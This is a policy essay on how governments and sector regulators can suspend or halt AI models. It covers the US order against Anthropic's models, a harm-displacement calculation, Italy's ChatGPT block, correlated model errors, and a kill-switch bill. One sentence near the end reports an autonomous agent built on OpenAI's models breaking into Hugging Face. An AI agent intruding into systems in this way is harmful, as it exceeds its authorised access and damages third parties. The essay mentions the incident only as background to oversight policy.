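Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "existential" in its complaint. Legion was also worried about falling behind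 competitors while the model was unavailable, though "existential" may be an exaggeration for the loss of a product that had been on sale for three days.

Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful. Judges usually decline to decide a dispute over an order that has been lifted. Legion could argue that the government might issue another one, but courts do not always accept that argument. The department can therefore still claim the power, and the next developer to receive such a letter will know little more about whether it is lawful than Anthropic did.

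Members of Congress also complained about the process. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, several asked the department to explain its new use of export controls. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to officials making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model.

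Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence. Several bills would replace improvised orders like this one with a legal power written specifically for blocking models.

### What regulated firms lost

The Commerce Department's order took two Anthropic models offline, which none of the sector regulators could clearly have done. The department did not have to show that the case involved a medical device, a car part or a supplier designated by a finance ministry, and it needed no safety standard for how hospitals, carmakers or banks used the models. Any of them using Fable 5 lost it at the same time as everyone else.

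It also had no duty to find out how the withdrawal would affect them. Kessler said that other departments do not necessarily review an "is informed" letter as they do a licence application. The procedure did not require officials to ask the FDA whether patients depended on the model, or bank supervisors whether lenders could manage without it. By contrast, before British financial regulators publish restrictions on a critical third party, they must be satisfied that the restrictions will not threaten financial stability.

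The omission did little visible damage in June because Fable 5 was only three days old. A hospital or bank would normally need much longer than three days to test a new model and build it into an important service. Products that ran on Anthropic's older models kept working, and customers who had switched to Fable 5 could switch back. The episode shows that a government can make a developer withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if whole industries had used the model for a year.

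Most of the reported losses involved development and security work. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* quotes a critic of Anthropic who said customers had been cut off mid-project and security teams had lost a tool for finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. No hospital, carmaker or bank appears to have publicly reported that a service to patients, drivers or borrowers stopped.

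In late May, British banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, which they wanted to use to check their own defences. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to provide it but that access was caught up in a process with the US administration, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. The June order may therefore have prolonged their wait more than it interrupted any work.

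Among sector regulators, the Bank of England came closest to responding publicly, though its officials mostly spoke about access to AI in general. On the day Lutnick lifted the order, deputy governor Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, recommended strengthening resilience through "domestic AI capabilities and capacity". In his July letter, Bailey accepted that some restriction on access to the most capable models was an important part of managing their risks, and called for more international cooperation. The Bank could therefore support restrictions in principle while worrying about another country imposing them without warning.

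The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their defences, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

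A similar order against an older model could do far more harm. If the department had restricted the model behind a bank's loan assistant, the assistant might have stopped that evening, before the bank had time to test a replacement. In its account of the Bank of England's July work on AI, the trade association UK Finance has warned that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

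### The request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

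OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave access to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and called the arrangement a short-term step. It also said this kind of government involvement should not become the long-term default, DW reports. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July.

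Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI faced no licence requirement or stated penalty. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing and sets up voluntary early government access for up to 30 days before a release.

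OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's two newest models offline. Kessler later told Congress that the bureau could limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the voluntary route, which made the connection between the two approaches fairly clear. A developer that receives a request from the White House now has to consider whether an order might follow.

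The delay was also much easier on customers, because nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 and so no hospital or bank had to replace it. But officials can delay a model only before its release, and a fault like Alder's might go unnoticed until the model has been in use for months.

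## What a suspension in one sector does to risk elsewhere

Most sector regulators can stop Alder only in their own industry. If a medical regulator suspends Alder, the shared fault keeps causing harm at the bank, the carmaker and the telephone company, but no more than it did before. The hospital still has to rank its patients, so its staff turn to something else. This is displacement, the movement of users, and of the risk they carry, to another tool or process after a suspension. Critics who object that sector suspensions shift risk elsewhere without reducing it conflate the risk that moves with the risk that stays where it was.

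When a suspension displaces risk, the new risk often falls on the same people. The patients who faced Alder's errors now face the errors of whatever replaces it, so the value of the suspension depends on how dangerous the replacement is.

### A calculation with four sectors

Suppose Alder causes 10 units of expected harm a year in each of health, banking, road transport and telephone services, for a total of 40 units. Expected harm is the probability of an injury or loss multiplied by how bad it would be. All the numbers in this example are invented.

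The medical regulator then suspends Alder. Hospitals move 60% of the work to another model, which does half as much harm as Alder on the same tasks. Another 30% returns to an older process, such as a nurse ranking patients by hand. For the remaining 10%, staff paste notes into a chatbot using their own accounts, without approval and without the triage company's instructions or safeguards.

| Where the work goes | Share of the work | Harm rate (Alder = 1) | Units of harm |
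|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 60% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| An older process | 30% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Unapproved use | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All health work | 100% | 0.69 | 6.9 |

Harm in health falls from 10 units to 6.9, and total harm from 40 to 36.9. If the other model drops the word "not" as often as Alder does, its harm rate is 1 instead of 0.5. Harm in health is then 9.9 units and the total is 39.9, so the suspension barely reduces harm.

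The general formula is:

New total = H − h(1 − R), where R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

H is the total harm before the suspension, and h is the harm in the suspended sector. Each w is the share of the work that goes to one replacement, and each r is that replacement's harm rate compared with Alder's. R is therefore the average of these rates, weighted by each replacement's share of the work. If some of the work stops, that share also needs a harm rate, because a patient whom nobody assesses can come to harm too.

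A suspension increases total harm when R is greater than 1. Harm in the other sectors does not affect this condition, because the suspension does not change it. A suspension can therefore be worth ordering even if most of the harm remains. In the example, even a perfect replacement could remove only 10 of the 40 units.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much rule-breaking a regulator can tolerate. Suppose unapproved use grows at the expense of the other model. If that model is half as harmful as Alder, the suspension does more harm than good once unapproved use exceeds 41% of the work. If it has the same fault as Alder, the limit is 12%.

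A model-wide halt would also cause displacement, because every sector would have to replace Alder, so displacement alone is not a reason to prefer one. If the same shares and rates applied in all four sectors, a model-wide halt would reduce the total to 27.6 units, or to 39.6 if the other model had the same fault. Unlike a suspension in one sector, it would also prevent hospital staff from reaching a hosted Alder through personal accounts, though they could still use a different chatbot.

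The length of a suspension also matters, because replacements are probably most dangerous when they are new. Suppose R is 1.3 for the first two weeks, while nurses relearn the old procedure, and 0.69 afterwards. The suspension would need almost two more weeks to offset the extra harm at the start, so one shorter than about four weeks would leave patients worse off overall.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

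In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority brought about a four-week block of ChatGPT. The block covered a whole country rather than one industry, but it let economists observe what people did when a popular model suddenly became unavailable.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They measured how activity changed in Italy relative to Austria, France and Spain, to separate the block's effect from other changes that week.

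Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, though they resolved fewer GitHub issues (bugs and other tasks). But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have struggled to spot ChatGPT's mistakes or been distracted by it.

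For those beginners, the older process may have had a harm rate below 1. This inference is tentative because the study measured programming output, not harm. ChatGPT was also a much weaker programmer in 2023 than current models, so a similar block today might well have a different effect.

The 2024 paper replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported a more dramatic result from a sample of about 8,000 GitHub users. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the suspension began, then recovered. However, releases were rare, and the same users' total activity did not fall significantly.

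Both versions found signs that people were getting round the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a Google index adjusted for country and period. The average increase over the week was about 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%, but use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

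These figures show that some people looked for a way round the block, but not how many kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on virtual private network use. They note that many employers forbid such tools on work devices, so people may have got round the block mainly at home. Hospital staff who did this would move patients' notes from a supervised system to a private laptop.

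The block also left GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, available in Italy. If the authority had been trying to address a fault in OpenAI's models, programmers could still have encountered it in Copilot.

### How US agencies replaced Claude

A larger test of switching came on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered most US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude at once, after the company refused to let the military use its models without its restrictions. He gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Private hospitals and banks could keep using Claude, so the order worked much like a suspension of one sector, the federal government.

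The government was not responding to a fault in Claude, so the episode is useful evidence about where people go when they lose access to a model, but much weaker evidence about whether they end up safer.

Most users affected by the suspension switched to another general-purpose model. Leaders at the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to stop using Claude, and agencies directed them to rivals such as OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). About 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude for programming. A Treasury spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that they had moved easily to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were trying xAI's Grok.

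Other agencies had less to replace or more difficulty replacing it. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing Claude and expected no effect on its work. NASA had one chatbot that used Claude and was planning a second, and it was unclear whether either had a backup model. HHS disabled access to Claude but was waiting for guidance on applications that used it indirectly. It told its divisions to identify those applications and possible alternatives but not to change anything yet.

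A regulator that suspended Alder might find that some deployers did not know they were using it. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to help investigate cybersecurity incidents, but through a tool from Andesite AI, which reached the model through Amazon's cloud. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's did not, although its engineers were using Claude every day.

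Available replacements were not always as good as the models they replaced. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Staff probably got worse answers to questions about recent events, at least until the department upgraded the chatbot again.

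OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic on classified systems within hours of the Pentagon's first move against the company, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But in mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving military operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

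By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). It finished more than a month after its deadline (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026). The move was delayed because Claude was part of several systems (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). A safety regulator could hardly allow seven months for such a move, but an order to disconnect at once would have left those systems without a tested replacement.

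Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, told reporters that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The technology chief of Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven system, said the switch away from Anthropic's models had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to present the move as a success, and neither gave error rates for the old and new models.

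The switch also harmed security. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that in June, during the dispute, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered for cyberdefence. Removing a tool that prevents harm can raise R above 1 even if the replacement introduces no errors.

Courts later disagreed about the legal measures behind the switch. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling let the Pentagon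 reject Claude for its own use but barred the government from ordering other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or telling contractors to end unrelated business with it.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two to one, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A sector suspension can therefore spread beyond its original target if customers also have to drop a supplier from work unrelated to the order.

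### Unapproved use

Unapproved use is the hardest quantity in the formula to measure, because people who break a rule have reason to hide it. It already seems common in workplaces without a suspension. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Some of their employers may have had no objection, so this figure is only an upper limit on rule-breaking in the sample.

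The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked more directly about workplace rules in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. That could include uploading confidential information to an approved tool as well as using a forbidden one. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers and KPMG sells advice on managing them, so both have an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

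Neither survey measured how much unapproved use a suspension adds. Someone who already uses a personal chatbot at work is not displaced when the regulator suspends the official tool, so the 10% in the example should include only the work that moves because of the suspension.

The temptation to work around a suspension depends on how much worse the approved alternative is. One US official told Vincent that they paid for a personal Claude subscription and did in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The article does not say that this broke any rule, and one person's estimate is weak evidence about a whole department. Still, the account suggests why hospitals might comply better with a suspension if they have a decent replacement ready.

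Unapproved use is likely to do more harm per task than approved use. A nurse using a public chatbot would not have the triage company's instructions or its tests of each update, and an error might not appear in the hospital's records. But the rate of 1.5 is a guess. A personal account could give the nurse a newer model without the fault in Alder, which might make unapproved use safer than the suspended tool.

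Customers and patients can also move without breaking any rule. If banks had to suspend a debt-advice tool built on Alder, some of their customers would probably ask a general chatbot instead. Mills found that one in five UK adults were already open to letting AI make decisions for them, with demand strongest in areas such as debt advice, pensions and investments. The Financial Conduct Authority could see the banks' use of Alder fall to zero while those customers received worse advice outside its regulatory perimeter.

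### Whether the replacement makes the same mistakes

In the example, the suspension reduces harm by 3.1 units if the other model is half as dangerous as Alder, but by only 0.1 if the other model has the same fault. The benefit of a suspension therefore depends heavily on whether models from different developers make the same mistakes.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) started much of the recent research on this question. An algorithmic monoculture exists when many organisations rely on the same algorithm to make decisions. In the paper's model, competing firms hire from one pool of applicants, using either a shared algorithm or their own independent judgement. The algorithm can be more accurate for each individual firm, yet the firms together may hire worse people when they all use it, even if it never breaks down. This is because independent judgements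 contain different information, and the firms lose some of it when they share one ranking.

Firms may not escape the risks of a monoculture by choosing different models, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

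Models from the same developer had slightly more similar errors. After accounting for accuracy and, where possible, other characteristics, a shared developer added about two percentage points of agreement on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across developers. A hospital that replaces one leading model with another may therefore see more of the same errors than it expects.

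Studies of particular tasks have also found that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

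Taking a majority vote among several models does not reliably solve the problem. In the Colombian study, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

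When several companies' models make the same errors, applying to all of them can give a person no better chance than applying to one. In an example from *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a loan applicant wrongly rejected by one bank's model may be rejected by every other bank they apply to. Kim and colleagues simulated this with job applications, letting each firm interview its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

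These results do not directly give the harm rate of a replacement. The 60% in the leaderboard study is how often two models agree when both are wrong, and it does not show how often the second model is wrong. A model that made a tenth as many errors as Alder would have a harm rate of about 0.1 even if all its errors matched Alder's. A model with entirely different errors could be as dangerous as Alder if it made as many.

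Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. A badly written question can lead every model to the same reasonable answer, which doesn't match the answer key. A tempting but incorrect option can have a similar effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair of models with the rate at which other models give matching wrong answers. It finds that differences in how models appear to generate their answers help predict which models will fail together.

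Economists also disagree about how much harm a monoculture does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible fall in overall welfare in one type of hiring market and concluded that the risk did not seem grave. It left open whether this holds in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. A small overall loss can still include serious harm to the people whom every firm rejects.

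Whether replacing Alder would help depends on why it drops the word "not". If the cause is a mistake in one version's training, another developer's model probably does not have the fault. If language models in general tend to lose negations in long passages, changing supplier may help little. The regulator could require the triage company to test the replacement on the notes that Alder misread, and on a sample of ordinary notes to catch new errors, without needing to settle the cause.

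Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model and now wanted several. Having several suppliers protects well against losing one of them, but less well against errors that their models share. A rush to the same few replacements can also create a new concentration. When federal agencies left Claude, many chose OpenAI or Google, so a fault in either company's models could now affect more of the government.

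### When the older process is more dangerous

The example assumes that a nurse working by hand does less harm than Alder, but an older process can do more harm than the technology a government stops. In one well-studied case, Germany shut eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and planned to close the rest by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power stations to estimate how the stations would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal-fired stations and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Burning more coal added to local air pollution, and a 2019 version of the study estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The 2022 version put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from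 such deaths.

The study could not measure the benefit of closing the reactors as precisely, because serious nuclear accidents are rare. It concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to believe that the benefit exceeded the harm. People who give more weight to a very unlikely disaster may still disagree.

Coal filled the gap because the power stations already existed and had spare capacity. Hospitals would probably also use whatever was already available, which might be a five-year-old paper form that their nurses had never used. In the four-sector example, if the other model was half as harmful as Alder, the older process would have to be more than 1.8 times as harmful as Alder to make the suspension counterproductive. If the other model had the same fault as Alder, the older process would only have to be slightly more than 0.8 times as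 harmful.

American law makes some allowance for this by limiting recalls of devices that hospitals depend on. But the Food and Drug Administration's order to stop using a device comes before any recall, so its staff would need some idea of what hospitals would do immediately afterwards. Germany's case shows a further complication, because some of its replacement electricity came from neighbouring countries, where the German government could not control any extra pollution. Similarly, a medical regulator may push work onto a general chatbot that it has no power to supervise.

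### What a partial suspension can achieve

The four-sector example treats every use of Alder as equally harmful, which makes partial suspensions look less useful than they can be. A wrong triage decision can kill someone, while a wrongly closed telephone account is usually a nuisance. Suppose instead that Alder causes 25 units of harm in health, 8 in banking, 5 in road transport and 2 in telephone services. The total is still 40, and R is still 0.69 everywhere. Suppose also that each sector loses useful service worth 3 units if it has to stop using Alder.

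| Sector | Harm from Alder | Harm avoided by stopping it | Useful service lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 25 | 7.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Banking | 8 | 2.48 | 3 | −0.52 |
| Road transport | 5 | 1.55 | 3 | −1.45 |
| Telephone services | 2 | 0.62 | 3 | −2.38 |
| All four | 40 | 12.40 | 12 | 0.40 |

On these numbers, suspending Alder in health alone is better than halting it everywhere. A model-wide halt avoids more harm, but the loss of useful service almost cancels out that benefit. The result would change if telephone companies could replace Alder cheaply or if the fault were more dangerous in cars. A model-wide halt would also take Alder away from students and shopkeepers, whose losses are not in the table.

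The first suspension might happen in the sector where the law makes it easiest, even if the danger is greater elsewhere. A bank supervisor can make a bank disconnect Alder without proving that the model is defective, while the American vehicle regulator must go through a longer procedure before it can order a recall.

A suspension in one sector still has the advantage of speed. If a medical regulator has enough evidence to stop the triage tool today, waiting for someone to build a case against the whole model would leave patients at risk for longer. The regulator can also restore the tool sooner, since it has to test only one use.

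A suspension in one sector can reduce harm in others by putting pressure on the developer to repair the fault. In the original example, there are 30 units of harm in the three remaining sectors. Suppose the medical suspension creates a 20% chance of a repair that would not otherwise happen, and the repair would remove half of that harm. The suspension would then prevent an expected three units of harm in those sectors, about as much as it prevents in health.

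Italy's block is encouraging because it also improved the position of people in other countries. OpenAI responded to the data-protection authority's concerns, and the authority lifted the block in late April 2023. The company gave people throughout Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training. It also added an age check, but only for users in Italy.

Anthropic responded quite differently to the American government. It had a large customer to lose, but went to court and kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute concerned the company's principles, and a developer would have less reason to defend a technical fault. But if medical customers brought in only a small part of Alder's revenue, the developer might still stop serving them and leave the fault in place for everyone else.

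A regulator can make a general repair more likely through the conditions it sets for ending the suspension. Accepting a filter that checks the triage company's notes for a missing "not" would do nothing for the bank, whereas accepting only a corrected version of Alder would require the developer to do work that could benefit every customer. But the medical suspension would probably last longer, and some patients would be worse off for the sake of a repair that mainly helped borrowers and drivers.

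## Proposals for closing the gap

A regulator that sees only its own sector's incidents may put them down to chance, and even one that knows a model is at fault may be unable to halt it. Regulators could share their evidence, or legislators could give them more power over suppliers. Bills before Congress would let a single department halt a model for all users. Another approach is to supervise the developer as a whole company, as bank supervisors do with banks. There is also a serious case for creating no new power, because harm occurs in particular uses, many of which sector regulators already control.

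### Coordination in the UK

The UK has no AI regulator. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own industries. It gave them no new legal powers to do so.

Four regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law. They share research and plan joint work, but the forum cannot issue orders. Medical and vehicle regulators are not members, so the forum covers only banking and telephone services among the four industries that use Alder.

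In his second recommendation, Mills calls coordination imperative because Britain has neither a dedicated AI regulator nor AI legislation that applies across industries. He wants the forum's members to work more closely on consumer protection and to consider how to involve other regulators. He also wants the FCA to build a closer relationship with the AI Security Institute so that the FCA learns early about new capabilities that could affect finance.

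Mills's most practical suggestion is a joint plan for responding to AI incidents. British financial authorities already have a plan for operational disruptions, the Authorities Response Framework, which applies whatever technology has failed. But Mills thinks an AI failure might spread widely and cross borders without threatening the financial system, and might involve organisations that had no part in earlier incidents. The new plan would set out when to escalate a problem and who does what, including who calls the model's developer and who compares incident reports. The authorities would rehearse it with their foreign counterparts.

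### Twelve incidents instead of three

Suppose that each of four regulators normally hears of one incident a year involving Alder. This year each hears of three. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

If the expected number of incidents per product per year, λ, is 1, the probability that a product has three or more in a year is 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + ½), or about 0.08. A regulator that watches 100 such products would see about eight of these clusters a year by chance, so it could reasonably decide not to investigate.

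Together the four regulators expected four incidents and have seen twelve. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, the probability of twelve or more is about one in 1,100. The combined count is very hard to explain as chance, even though no regulator has learned anything new about its own industry.

Pooling also makes regulators more likely to notice a fault. Suppose they investigate only when they see so many incidents that chance would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time. A regulator working alone then needs five incidents, while the group needs ten in total. If the fault triples the true rate of incidents in every industry, a lone regulator has an 18% chance of reaching its threshold within a year, and the group has a 76% chance.

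The calculation assumes that the counts are independent and that use of Alder has not changed, and it can mislead if either assumption is wrong. A newspaper story about one death may prompt people in every industry to report old problems. Use of Alder may also have grown. If it had doubled, the regulators should have expected eight incidents, and the probability of twelve or more would be about 0.11. The regulators therefore need to know how much people use the model as well as how often it fails.

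Pooling incident counts across regulators can hide a fault that affects only one industry. If the medical regulator sees five incidents and three others see one each, the medical count alone has a probability of about 0.004. The combined count of eight has a probability of about 0.05, which is much less alarming. Regulators should therefore look at both the combined count and the count for each industry.

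The reports also need to identify the model, which they might not do today. Asking for the model's name and version on every form would take little effort, though some deployers would have to ask their suppliers first. British law restricts what the FCA can pass on about the firms it supervises, but regulators could compare simple counts without sharing much confidential information.

Critics of the British approach can fairly say that better coordination does not replace legal authority. After pooling their reports, the regulators have the same powers as before. They could suspend Alder in all four industries at about the same time, which would come close to halting the model across the products they oversee. But each would still have to satisfy its own legal test, and the American vehicle regulator's procedure is slow. The public chatbot would keep running, and the developer would have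 no duty to repair the fault.

Evidence can itself put some pressure on a developer. A developer can blame one customer's instructions for three errors, but it would have trouble explaining the same error in four unrelated products. Once regulators have told it about the pattern, it also has a weaker defence if it keeps advertising the model as reliable. This work can start now. Mills thinks the authorities can do most of it through existing arrangements, provided their leaders keep it going.

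### More power over suppliers

As part of his first recommendation, Mills also suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen legal powers by changing three existing regimes.

The first proposal is to extend the powers in the critical third parties regime, which Mills notes are currently restricted to systemic issues. If the government extended them to widespread harm to consumers, the FCA might be able to direct Alder's developer to fix the loan fault without showing that the fault threatened financial stability.

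Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a particular activity under FCA rules without making every company that does it apply for full authorisation. Mills wants the FCA to have direct powers under the regime. The FCA could then, for example, write rules for chatbots that recommend ways of dealing with debt, covering technology companies as well as banks.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Mills would give the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Act. This might help with the developer's public chatbot, whose users are consumers, but it would help less with the loan assistant, because there the developer's customer is the bank.

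Ofcom and the US National Credit Union Administration also have gaps in their powers. The appeal of giving sector regulators authority over general-purpose AI models is that people who understand the harm would make the decision. A medical regulator can judge how dangerous a delay in triage is, which a homeland security official probably cannot do.

Several regulators could give one developer conflicting orders. The FCA might tell the developer to keep an older version of Alder running because banks have tested it, while the medical regulator might order that version withdrawn because it misreads patients' notes. The developer could run a separate version for each industry, but would then have to find and fix every fault several times. Regulators in other countries could add their own demands.

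Parliament could reduce this problem by making regulators consult each other before directing a shared supplier, as British financial regulators already must. It could also put one regulator in charge of each developer. That regulator would have to weigh harm to patients against harm to borrowers, which few sector regulators have the expertise or the legal duty to do. The case for giving the decision to a body other than a sector regulator gets stronger as a fault affects more industries.

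The FCA can only ask for these powers. Mills recommends them for the long term and wants any intervention to be gradual and based on evidence of actual harm.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

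The bill would give the power to halt a model to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The bill sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the AI system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a programming interface or hosted service, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

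The bill would probably cover Alder's developer. It would cover a cloud host that sells access to Alder only if the host earned enough from the model itself. The bill fits open-weight models badly, because the developer may earn little from a model that people can download for free, and a download may not count as a hosted service. Later rules could change this, because the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their models' parameters when updating the definitions.

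Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, and shut the model down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that posed a risk of a covered incident or broke the law or the terms of service. In principle, the power to suspend a use pattern might let a company cut off medical use alone, although Alder's developer would still have trouble recognising such use.

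The Secretary would have to consider requiring graduated responses to credible risks. A company could slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or suspend it before shutting it down. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. That last step would be the most useful to a hospital or bank, which might otherwise lose its tool before testing a replacement.

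When the department writes its rules, the Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause on emergency orders does not repeat this duty. It requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the Secretary could order a shutdown without any express duty to check which hospitals, for example, would lose the model.

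An emergency order would require a finding that a covered incident has already happened. Before issuing it, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, keep the model's parameters and records, and warn operators and users where practicable. The department would check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

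The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

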